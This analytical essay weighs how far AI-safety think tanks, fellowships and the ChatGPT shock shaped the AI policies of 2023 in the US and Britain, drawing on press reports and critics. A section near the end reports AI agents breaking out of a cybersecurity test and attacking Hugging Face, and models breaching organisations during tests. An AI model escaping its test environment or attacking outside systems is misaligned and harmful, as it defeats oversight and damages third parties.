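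RAND had more success with Executive Order 14110. In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" that he expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. His remark is better evidence than a later claim of credit would be, because he made it privately and before the order came out, though a chief executive has reason to exaggerate to his own staff.

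Accounts differ on how much RAND did. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny to ask for a full explanation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing a December 2023 Politico article, Cruz wrote that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting duties for developers of large models. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible, since his staff could have sent text to the White House without him.

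Cruz wrote his letter to attack the order. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies; most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. His strongest new point was that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. But Biden signed the order only 41 days later, and the White House must have been drafting it for some time by then. Alstott may have been describing ideas he had already discussed with officials. The match shows that RAND and the White House had similar ideas, but not which of them had each idea first.

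Buchanan is a second connection to the early period. In 2019 he was a CSET fellow, and by December 2024 he was the White House's special adviser for AI, as CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) records. The press has linked him more specifically to the chip controls than to the order. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* repeats the news site Semafor's description of him as one of the controls' "key architects". His post makes it very likely that he worked on AI policy in general, but it doesn't show that he added anything to the order that another adviser would have left out.

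RAND's 2023 work reaches level 3 because RAND acknowledged contributing recommendations to a binding order. The counterfactual case is moderate for the wording of section 4 and weak for the order as a whole. The White House had already obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in July, and other researchers had published similar proposals. Work done before 2020 is linked to the order only through the careers of a few people, so it rates level 0, with a weak counterfactual case. RAND's reply to Cruz, or the drafts it sent to the White House, could change both ratings.

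### The fellows in Congress

Politico's October article is best known for its account of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the institute's first group of fellows. Horizon paid the fellows' salaries while they worked in government offices and think tanks. In the Senate, they worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the majority leader with AI legislation, and for Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing regime. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments.

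Horizon came partly out of CSET, where its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, was a researcher by April 2020. This was an effect of the early money, since CSET, founded in 2019, trained someone who co-founded Horizon in 2022. But Open Philanthropy paid for the fellows' posts later, when governments were already becoming interested in AI.

Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, and found photographs of at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023. It implied that the fellows were steering legislation towards catastrophic risk, and critics made that charge more directly. But it didn't identify a clause that a fellow had written or a senator whose mind a fellow had changed.

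The people it named disputed the implication. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, choose offices for its fellows or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Heinrich's office said that he decides his own policies. Young's spokesperson said that the senator's fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said that the committee's fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

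The reply about screening needs a qualification, because an advertisement can attract people who already agree, which makes strict screening unnecessary. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. Horizon's website no longer had this wording by October 2023.

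Lazzaro (2023) retold the story in stronger terms in Fortune's newsletter on AI, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence and that the fellows were directly influencing AI policy. But Horizon listed its fellows on its website, which Politico used as a source. A former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics had made a narrower complaint to Politico, that paying through Horizon obscured where the money came from.

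Any claim that these fellows had influence faces a serious problem, because someone else might have filled their posts. Congress has few staff who understand technology, and other programmes, such as TechCongress, also supply fellows. Without Horizon, some offices would have taken a fellow from elsewhere and some would have had nobody. Comparing bills from offices with Horizon fellows to bills from similar offices without them would be a start, though an office interested in AI risk is more likely to ask for such a fellow in the first place. On the public record, the fellowships are at level 0 for federal AI legislation, and the case that legislation would have been different without them is weak.

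### Oxford, Cambridge and the British taskforce

The British government's March 2023 white paper on AI dealt with existential risk in only four words, "high impact, low probability". In April the government announced a £100 million taskforce, mainly to develop Britain's own ability to build large models. By September ministers were calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its main subject was safety. It became the AI Safety Institute in November. Politico's London investigation, published in September, attributed part of this change to people with ties to effective altruism.

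The taskforce's chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times in April of a race to build "God-like AI". His arrival in June brought a new emphasis on safety, and such a change can show that a person wasn't replaceable. But ministers appointed him after he had published his views, so they may have chosen him because they had already begun to agree with him. He also had no post at the Oxford or Cambridge centres in the early period, so little of whatever difference he made can be credited to them.

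One of the taskforce's first two researchers was David Krueger, a Cambridge academic with a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. His student Nitarshan Rajkumar had been advising the technology department since April. Three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had money from donors in the effective altruism movement. People worried about catastrophic risk were therefore well represented at the taskforce, but most of the connections date from after 2020.

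Whittlestone is a better example of an early tie. She was a researcher at CFI before 2020, and by August 2023 she was informally advising several teams in the technology department and arranging a formal secondment of one day a week. According to its own memo, her think tank also presented *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper, to the prime minister's special advisers and senior officials. Two months later the government announced that the summit would focus on frontier AI. The paper may have influenced that choice, but the AI companies were using the same term, and some of their staff had helped write the paper.

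Leung's career is the most direct link between the early period and the institute. She worked at GovAI in its first years and co-wrote a 2020 paper with Dafoe and Flynn on how AI companies might share very large profits. She then worked at OpenAI, joined the British government and became the institute's chief technology officer. She arrived in the autumn of 2023, so she can't have caused the government to set up the taskforce that April, but she could have affected what it tested and how. An early testing plan with her name on it, or a colleague's account of a disagreement she won, might be evidence that she did.

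The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its AI policy and pointed to the range of people it had consulted. It also said that Matt Clifford, who was helping to organise the summit, was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". But in June Clifford had told a conference of effective altruists that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government, because there was a "huge gap of knowledge" on both sides. His remark suggests that officials had trouble finding people who knew the subject, so without the Oxford and Cambridge centres they would have had fewer candidates and might have relied more on the companies.

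Two people at CSER gave Politico different explanations. Luke Kemp, a research affiliate, described a deliberate push to move people from existential risk organisations into policy jobs, and had told colleagues he disliked it. Haydn Belfield noted that such organisations had been petitioning the government for years. He doubted they had got any better at it and thought instead that the world had become worse. His remark is more credible because he was playing down his own side's achievement.

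The Oxford and Cambridge centres rate level 0 for influence on the creation of the taskforce and the institute, and the counterfactual case is weak. They also rate level 0 for influence on the institute's early programme, because no public document connects a particular part of it to their work before 2020. The counterfactual case for the programme is moderate, because the government needed specialists within months and the centres had spent years training some of the few who existed.

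## Would the policies of 2023 have come anyway, and what do insiders and critics say?

There are four common explanations for the policies of 2023, and almost everyone who offers one has something to gain from it. Some insiders credit the AI safety community, while others think it wasted its chance. Critics say a rich network turned governments towards the wrong problems, and many people point to ChatGPT. Haydn Belfield gave one of these explanations when he told Politico that the world had become worse rather than the petitioners better.

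### Insiders who claim success

Belfield's own survey of 2020 is the most careful version of the case for success. Belfield treated AI researchers and campaigners as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. Political scientists give nuclear scientists and strategists part of the credit for the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. From the political scientist Mai'a Cross he took five conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments:

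- The issue is uncertain, and people care about it.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The field has respected data, deals with technical systems, and fits the goals that institutions already have.
- The experts get involved early, or at a technocratic stage.
- They are credible, and more united and certain than their opponents.

He thought the AI community met all of these fairly well. But his examples of respected data were measurements of bias and error in machine-learning systems, which are concerns of AI ethics. Nobody had comparable data on machines that escape human control, so the safety groups were in a weaker position on their central concern than the AI community as a whole.

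Belfield expected the subject to become less novel, its terms more fixed and its politics more heated. He concluded that "the window of influence may be shrinking", though he doubted that it would close. In 2023 there was more opportunity for influence than ever before. He had partly allowed for this, since he expected technical breakthroughs, including in language models, to keep creating new policy problems. The politics did become more heated in 2024 and 2025, with the fight over SB 1047 and President Trump's cancellation of Biden's order. Governments listened most in 2023, even though experts were less united than in 2015, with Hinton and Bengio now openly disagreeing with LeCun. Either unity matters less than Cross thought, or a big enough event makes up for the lack of it.

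Many of the successes Belfield listed were won by people outside the safety organisations, such as the Google employees whose protest led the company not to renew its Project Maven contract. He explained such successes partly by bargaining power, because companies could not easily replace AI specialists and so had to listen to them. The specialists have much less bargaining power over governments, since ministers don't employ them and lose little if they resign.

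He worked at CSER and was an associate fellow of CFI, so his employers stood to benefit from a record of success. But his claims about governments are modest. He wrote that activists had informed negotiations and shaped the terms of debate, and he did not credit them with getting any law passed.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw the community's influence in an AI policy roadmap that a bipartisan group of US senators published in May 2024, which had a section on safeguarding against AI risks. This is thin evidence, because by then officials in most rich countries were writing about AI risks, whether or not they had met anyone from a safety group.

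### Insiders who see a missed chance

Other insiders agree that the movement had access but criticise how it used that access. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game", in which people who worried about AI took jobs in laboratories, governments and think tanks instead of organising the public. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field excluded the public "by design", for what seemed like good strategic reasons.

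Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, blames a concern with respectability for think tanks softening their message to politicians about the risk of extinction. He thinks most politicians had never heard of this risk, but think tanks acted as if they had and needed persuading. His evidence is that the advocacy group ControlAI, in a campaign he devised, briefed more than 150 British politicians on the risk directly.

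A commenter on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* argued that plenty of MPs dislike AI anyway, so 35 signatures on a statement proved little. The commenter had also found a speech by one of the MPs, Ben Lake, that relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, a group that tests AI models. Alfour thinks that kind of technical work distracts from telling politicians about extinction.

The record before 2020 supports Alfour only in part, because frankness does not seem to have worked any better than tact before ChatGPT. The 2015 research letter didn't mention extinction, and the Cambridge researchers advised the European experts against "robot apocalypse" stories. But Huw Price and Owen Cotton-Barratt spoke plainly to the Commons committee about machines as capable as people, and the committee still left catastrophic risk out of the remit of the Commission it proposed. In Brussels, Thomas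 Metzinger's bluntness about long-term risks led to the deletion of most of the section on them.

Insiders still disagree about how to promote AI safety policy. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that politicians who adopt a safety rule for reasons other than extinction risk will get systems that are safe only "until they're smart enough to kill you". A technology founder new to the field complains in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that safety groups already lead with extinction, and that people respond better to concrete harms close at hand. *The invisible side of AI governance* defends quiet work in ministries and international forums, arguing that the community undervalues this work because nobody sees it.

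Anton Leicht, of the AI policy think tank KIRA, thinks the mistake was nearly the opposite of the one Alfour describes. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argues that safety groups saw ChatGPT as an opportunity to change policy and pushed for binding rules too early. They had to describe dangers that did not exist yet, such as models that could help make a pathogen. When tests then showed that current models gave limited help with this, officials trusted the groups less. The rules also imposed paperwork immediately, while any benefit would come later, and opponents of regulation learned to work together during the fight over SB 1047.

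Leicht doubted that two years of effort had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. He would have concentrated on the AI safety institutes, which met little resistance and could build credibility for later. He conceded that this advice is worse if AI might become dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first to alert governments.

Alfour's diagnosis deserves somewhat less weight because he recommends what his own organisation does. Leicht is more credible because he works on AI policy and told his own field that it had little to show for two years of work.

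### Critics who see a funded network

The most substantial academic criticism is Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They began the research in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to AI safety work, shortly before his company collapsed. They studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their view, these practices form a single community that recruits people, supplies them with beliefs and places them in companies, universities and policy organisations.

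This study of how a community sustains itself isn't designed to show which policies the community changed. Shazeda Ahmed has made stronger claims in interviews. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the community's influence on media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective". In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that the field gets far more funding than work on everyday harms, and that some of the money is used to place journalists in major newsrooms.

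AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that companies might welcome concern about superintelligence because it costs them nothing in the near term. If AI stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore look responsible by funding safety research while it avoids questions about energy use or manipulation of its customers.

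Loi and colleagues' main example of influence on a government is Max Katz, a fellow whom an Open Philanthropy programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI, and Loi and colleagues say this demonstrates "direct institutional influence channels". But Heinrich had already co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which probably explains both why he was chosen to lead and why he wanted such a fellow.

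David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the same donors from the opposite political side. He argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a few donors linked to effective altruism have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

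The poll does not support him. The polling firm Ipsos had asked the same question in late 2021, before the campaigns of 2023, and 78% of Chinese and 35% of American respondents agreed. The gap already existed, and Americans became slightly more positive during the years when the donors were supposedly frightening them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears these donors pay to publicise.

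Academic critics mainly argue that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke this argument into steps and tested each one. For it to hold, talk of extinction would have to lead to, for example, more investment in AI or more power for technology executives, and those effects would have to reduce the attention paid to present harms. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment boom, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

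American policy gives the charge little support, since Biden's executive order had whole sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy. Britain is a much better example for the critics. The government devoted the Bletchley summit to the most capable models, and more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had left out the people AI was already affecting.

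### Why opponents agree on a large estimate

Insiders who claim success and critics who see a funded network disagree about whether the influence was good, but both say there was a lot of it. Their agreement is weak evidence, because all of them would probably give a large estimate even if the true influence were small. A large estimate helps an institute raise money and a university score well in a national assessment. It also makes a critic's target seem more important, and gives people in AI ethics an explanation of why governments listened to someone else. It allowed Sacks, an investor who opposed most regulation, to attribute public distrust of AI to a few rich people's money.

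At least two insiders, Belfield speaking to Politico and Leicht discussing his own field, have pointed to a smaller effect, against their own interest.

### The view that events did it

ChatGPT was the first of five events within six months that brought AI to the attention of heads of government.

| Date | Event | Part played by safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None directly |
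| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The Alignment Research Center tested the model beforehand |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause | FLI organised it |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | None known |
| 30 May 2023 | One-sentence statement compares AI's extinction risk to pandemics and nuclear war | The Center for AI Safety organised it |

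Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT caused the interest in AI, which then caused the worry about extinction. Leicht also starts his account with ChatGPT, though he thinks the safety groups' choices mattered afterwards. Crediting ChatGPT suits ministers, who would rather say they responded to the facts than to a lobby. It also suits safety groups when critics accuse them of manipulating governments.

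Hinton is the best evidence for the view that the policies of 2023 would have come anyway. He had signed the mild letter of 2015 but had not become a campaigner. He said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and denied that he left to criticise it. He explained that recent language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might outthink people, which no hearing or set of principles had done.

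But safety groups ran two of the five events, both of them publicity campaigns. The Center for AI Safety only began in 2022, so the earlier organisations contributed little to its statement, whereas FLI had been collecting signatures since 2015 and knew whom to ask.

These explanations are compatible if, as the political scientist John Kingdon argued, governments act when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. On that view, ChatGPT made the problem pressing, and the safety groups could still have affected how governments responded. Separating the explanations requires looking at cases where they predict different outcomes.

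| Explanation | Timing | Content | Place | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early success | Official concern before ChatGPT | Proposals from before 2020 | Strongest action near the early groups | Lasting policies |
| Missed chance | Private concern, little public action | Mild measures | Weak action even near the groups | Policies that a new government easily undoes |
| Funded network | Concern that follows the money | Distant risks in place of present harms | Action where donors spend | Policies that suit companies |
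| Events | Sudden change after November 2022 | Rules about what ChatGPT visibly did | Similar action everywhere | Policies that fade with public attention |

### Timing: what governments said in 2021 and 2022

Britain's 2021 strategy, with its sentence about "non-aligned" AI, shows that official concern came before ChatGPT, but that concern didn't last long. In a July 2022 policy paper on regulating AI, the government told regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical or low ones. Its white paper of 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, still mentioned existential risk only in passing.

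The change came in the next eight weeks. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later he announced the summit. The statement on extinction came out on 30 May, too late to have caused the change, though it may have helped bring about the summit. The pause letter, Hinton's departure and Ian Hogarth's article on "God-like AI" all came at roughly the right time to have contributed to the change. The government had known about the long-term argument for at least 18 months and had done very little about it, which is what one would expect if events triggered the change.

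American documents look similar. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT. It dealt with discrimination, privacy and unsafe systems, but did not address losing control of AI. Congress did pass a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act that December, which required the government to assess dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and threats from emerging technology. Two senators had introduced the bill in June, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't explain it, and it uses the vocabulary of existential risk research. But it set no rules for AI developers.

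The timing therefore suggests that events best explain when governments acted. It is also consistent with a smaller claim, that somebody had already put the idea into official documents, where ministers could find it once they wanted it.

### Content: which proposals lay ready

ChatGPT's visible faults were that it invented facts, wrote students' essays, and had been trained on copyrighted text and personal data. A government that reacted only to these would have written rules about accuracy, schools, copyright and privacy. The duty to report training runs based on their number of arithmetic operations, and the tests for help with biological weapons, came from people who had been thinking about other dangers, since nothing about using the chatbot would suggest either policy.

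Much of this already existed when ministers started to look for it. In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems, which is close to what the British institute later did. In the pause letter, FLI asked for tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, outside audits, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Seven months later, Biden's order required reporting on large models and computing clusters and told officials to develop guidance on watermarks, but it did not include a pause or new liability.

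The content of the policies is therefore the best evidence against the view that events alone explain them. It is weaker evidence that the early groups had influence, because the detailed proposals date from 2020 to 2023. Two of the policies' most likely sources, the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* and Jeff Alstott's plan for licences, appeared after ChatGPT. Company staff also helped write several of the proposals, and companies had their own reasons to prefer rules about future models to rules about copyright.

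Governments also used existing proposals from AI ethics. The civil rights sections of Biden's order continued the work of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The order's drafters would hardly have given so much space to the concerns of the safety groups' rivals if the safety groups had captured the order, as some critics imply.

### Place: countries with and without such networks

ChatGPT reached most of the world within months, but governments responded in very different ways. Italy's data protection authority blocked it for about four weeks from 31 March 2023 because of how OpenAI handled personal data. China's rules for generative AI took effect that August and dealt mainly with the content that chatbots could show the public. Neither country had a large network of existential risk organisations, and both acted before Britain or the United States did. Events alone therefore produced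 regulation, but not regulation about catastrophe.

Catastrophic risk was most prominent in Britain and the United States, where the early groups worked and most of their funding went. That supports the insiders who claim success and the critics equally. But these countries also had DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a government with a leading laboratory on its territory has other reasons to think about the most capable models. Britain's leaders also wanted an international role after leaving the European Union. There are too few countries to separate these causes statistically.

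France is a partial exception that offers a little evidence. It had well-known AI researchers and a promising company, Mistral, but no AI safety group as prominent as those in Oxford or Cambridge. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act, and Leicht wrote a year later that the French government seemed to have made interfering with safety efforts a priority. Having a national AI company but no strong safety community seems to have pushed policy away from the safety groups' aims. However, Mistral was trying to catch up, and companies in that position have more to lose from new rules than the leaders do.

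The pattern is less informative for later policies because governments copied each other. Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, and South Korea passed a law that ties safety duties to the computing power used in training. Neither country had a network like the one in Washington or London, but by then both could take ideas from Britain, the G7 or Biden's order.

### Survival: what outlasted changes of government

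In December 2024 Leicht expected the American gains to be fragile and the British ones to last, and he was mostly right. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Britain's Labour government, which had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it.

The American AI Safety Institute also survived, which surprised some of its supporters. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it continued to test models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, but the institutes' survival supports Leicht's argument that institutions are more durable than rules.

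State legislation turned out better than Leicht feared. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law within 13 months of his article. Both are less demanding than SB 1047, but their passage is evidence against the idea that the fight over that bill had ruined the chances of any later one.

Most of the policies that lasted cost companies little: institutes with few powers, duties to publish plans, and reports after something has gone wrong. Critics who say that the safety agenda serves industry can point to this pattern. Ordinary lobbying explains it equally well, since companies fought expensive rules and often won, as they would have if nobody had ever worried about human extinction.

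Biden's order ended because his party lost an election, largely over other matters, so the policies did not simply fade as people got used to chatbots. A policy's survival depends so much on who wins elections that it is fairly weak evidence of who caused the policy.

### How far did the AI agent incidents of 2026 move governments?

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, the model distributor, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). No comparable incidents were known in 2023, so if events alone change policy, these should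 have changed it a great deal.

The American government's main response was a voluntary accord. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Two weeks earlier, Trump had rejected guardrails for AI altogether (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, September 2026). The United States and China also agreed to start a dialogue on what Washington calls "super intelligence" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

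According to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), the Federal Trade Commission began investigating the leading laboratories before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so that investigation was not a response to it. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry is about the breach, Axios reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026), but it creates no binding rules. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI.

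The accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. In 2023 the White House obtained its first voluntary promises from companies 233 days after ChatGPT's release, so by that measure the 2026 reaction was about three times as fast. As of early October, no national government is known to have passed a binding law in response to the attack. But it is too early to call the response weak, because Biden issued a binding order 101 days after the 2023 promises, and Trump may yet do the same.

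In 2026, as in 2023, events were combined with other pressures for regulation. The safety groups were much larger than in 2023, proposals for audits and incident reports were widespread, and OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Yet in the twelve weeks after an attack by AI agents, the American government made only promises. The comparison suggests that in 2023 the politics of the government in power mattered at least as much as the shock of ChatGPT.

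Leicht thought AI safety would be much harder to turn into a partisan issue once the risks were tangible, but the president's first instinct was still to reject regulation, which counts against that part of his argument. The insiders' complaint about attention to the wrong dangers has also persisted. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by the head of a think tank, argues that the release of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, created a brief opportunity in 2026, but that policy-makers were still worrying about the wrong risks.

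### Did the warnings help to start OpenAI?

If early warnings about AI led to the creation of OpenAI, then ChatGPT was not independent of those warnings. Critics make this charge about the whole industry. The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement before turning against it, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all emerged from a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Without them, Torres said, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI [artificial general intelligence] right now". Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, sees the transhumanist project as coming first and the talk of safety as a way for transhumanists to make it respectable.

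The evidence on OpenAI is unusually good because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. Musk praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and recommended the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). OpenAI opened that December.

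This is nearly conclusive evidence, because Altman gave his reason privately, seven months before OpenAI existed and nine years before the lawsuit. Other exhibits from the 2026 trial are consistent with it. In one that Tech Emails lists, the founders share Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported evidence that Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook.

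Testimony at the trial is weaker evidence, because both sides wanted to look like the ones truly committed to safety. Musk and Altman have both said they wanted to develop AGI safely for everyone's benefit, according to ABC News. Musk traced OpenAI to a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to machines. Fortune (2026) and most other reporters of the trial repeated this story. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, but the New York Times has dated it to July 2015. If the later date is right, Altman had already proposed the project, so the quarrel can't have started it. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) records an OpenAI employee's testimony that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk over safety.

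The founders also had other motives. Altman's email promised "startup-like compensation", and the wish to beat Google need not have come from philosophy. They also ignored much of what they had read. Altman responded to the danger of AI by entering the race to build it, although Bostrom had warned in his book that such a race would tempt developers to neglect safety.

There is a strong case that fear of unsafe AI contributed to OpenAI's founding, and a moderate one that *Superintelligence* did. Little connects the founding to the letters, principles and hearings that make up the early policy work, except that Musk met many of the people involved in that work at the Puerto Rico conference. Musk also tried to influence policy himself. He testified that he met President Obama in 2015 and "really just wanted to warn him about AI", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony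 vs. OpenAI* (2026). The meeting had no known result, so it rates level 0.

The wider charge is stronger for some companies than for others. DeepMind began in 2010, before any of the efforts of 2014 to 2019, though Jaan Tallinn was an early investor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 largely over safety, and Tallinn led their first funding round, so the network helped start that company quite directly.

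OpenAI's founding matters for policy only if the public would otherwise have gotten a system like ChatGPT later. Google had invented the underlying technique and in 2021 had shown its own chatbot, LaMDA, but it hesitated to release it. Without OpenAI, an equally good chatbot might have reached the public a year or more after November 2022, and the policies of 2023 would probably have come later too. In that case, the early warnings affected those policies most by contributing to OpenAI's founding, an effect on policy that nobody intended and no university has claimed. It would be an odd success, because the dangerous systems would also have arrived earlier, leaving governments no extra time to prepare.
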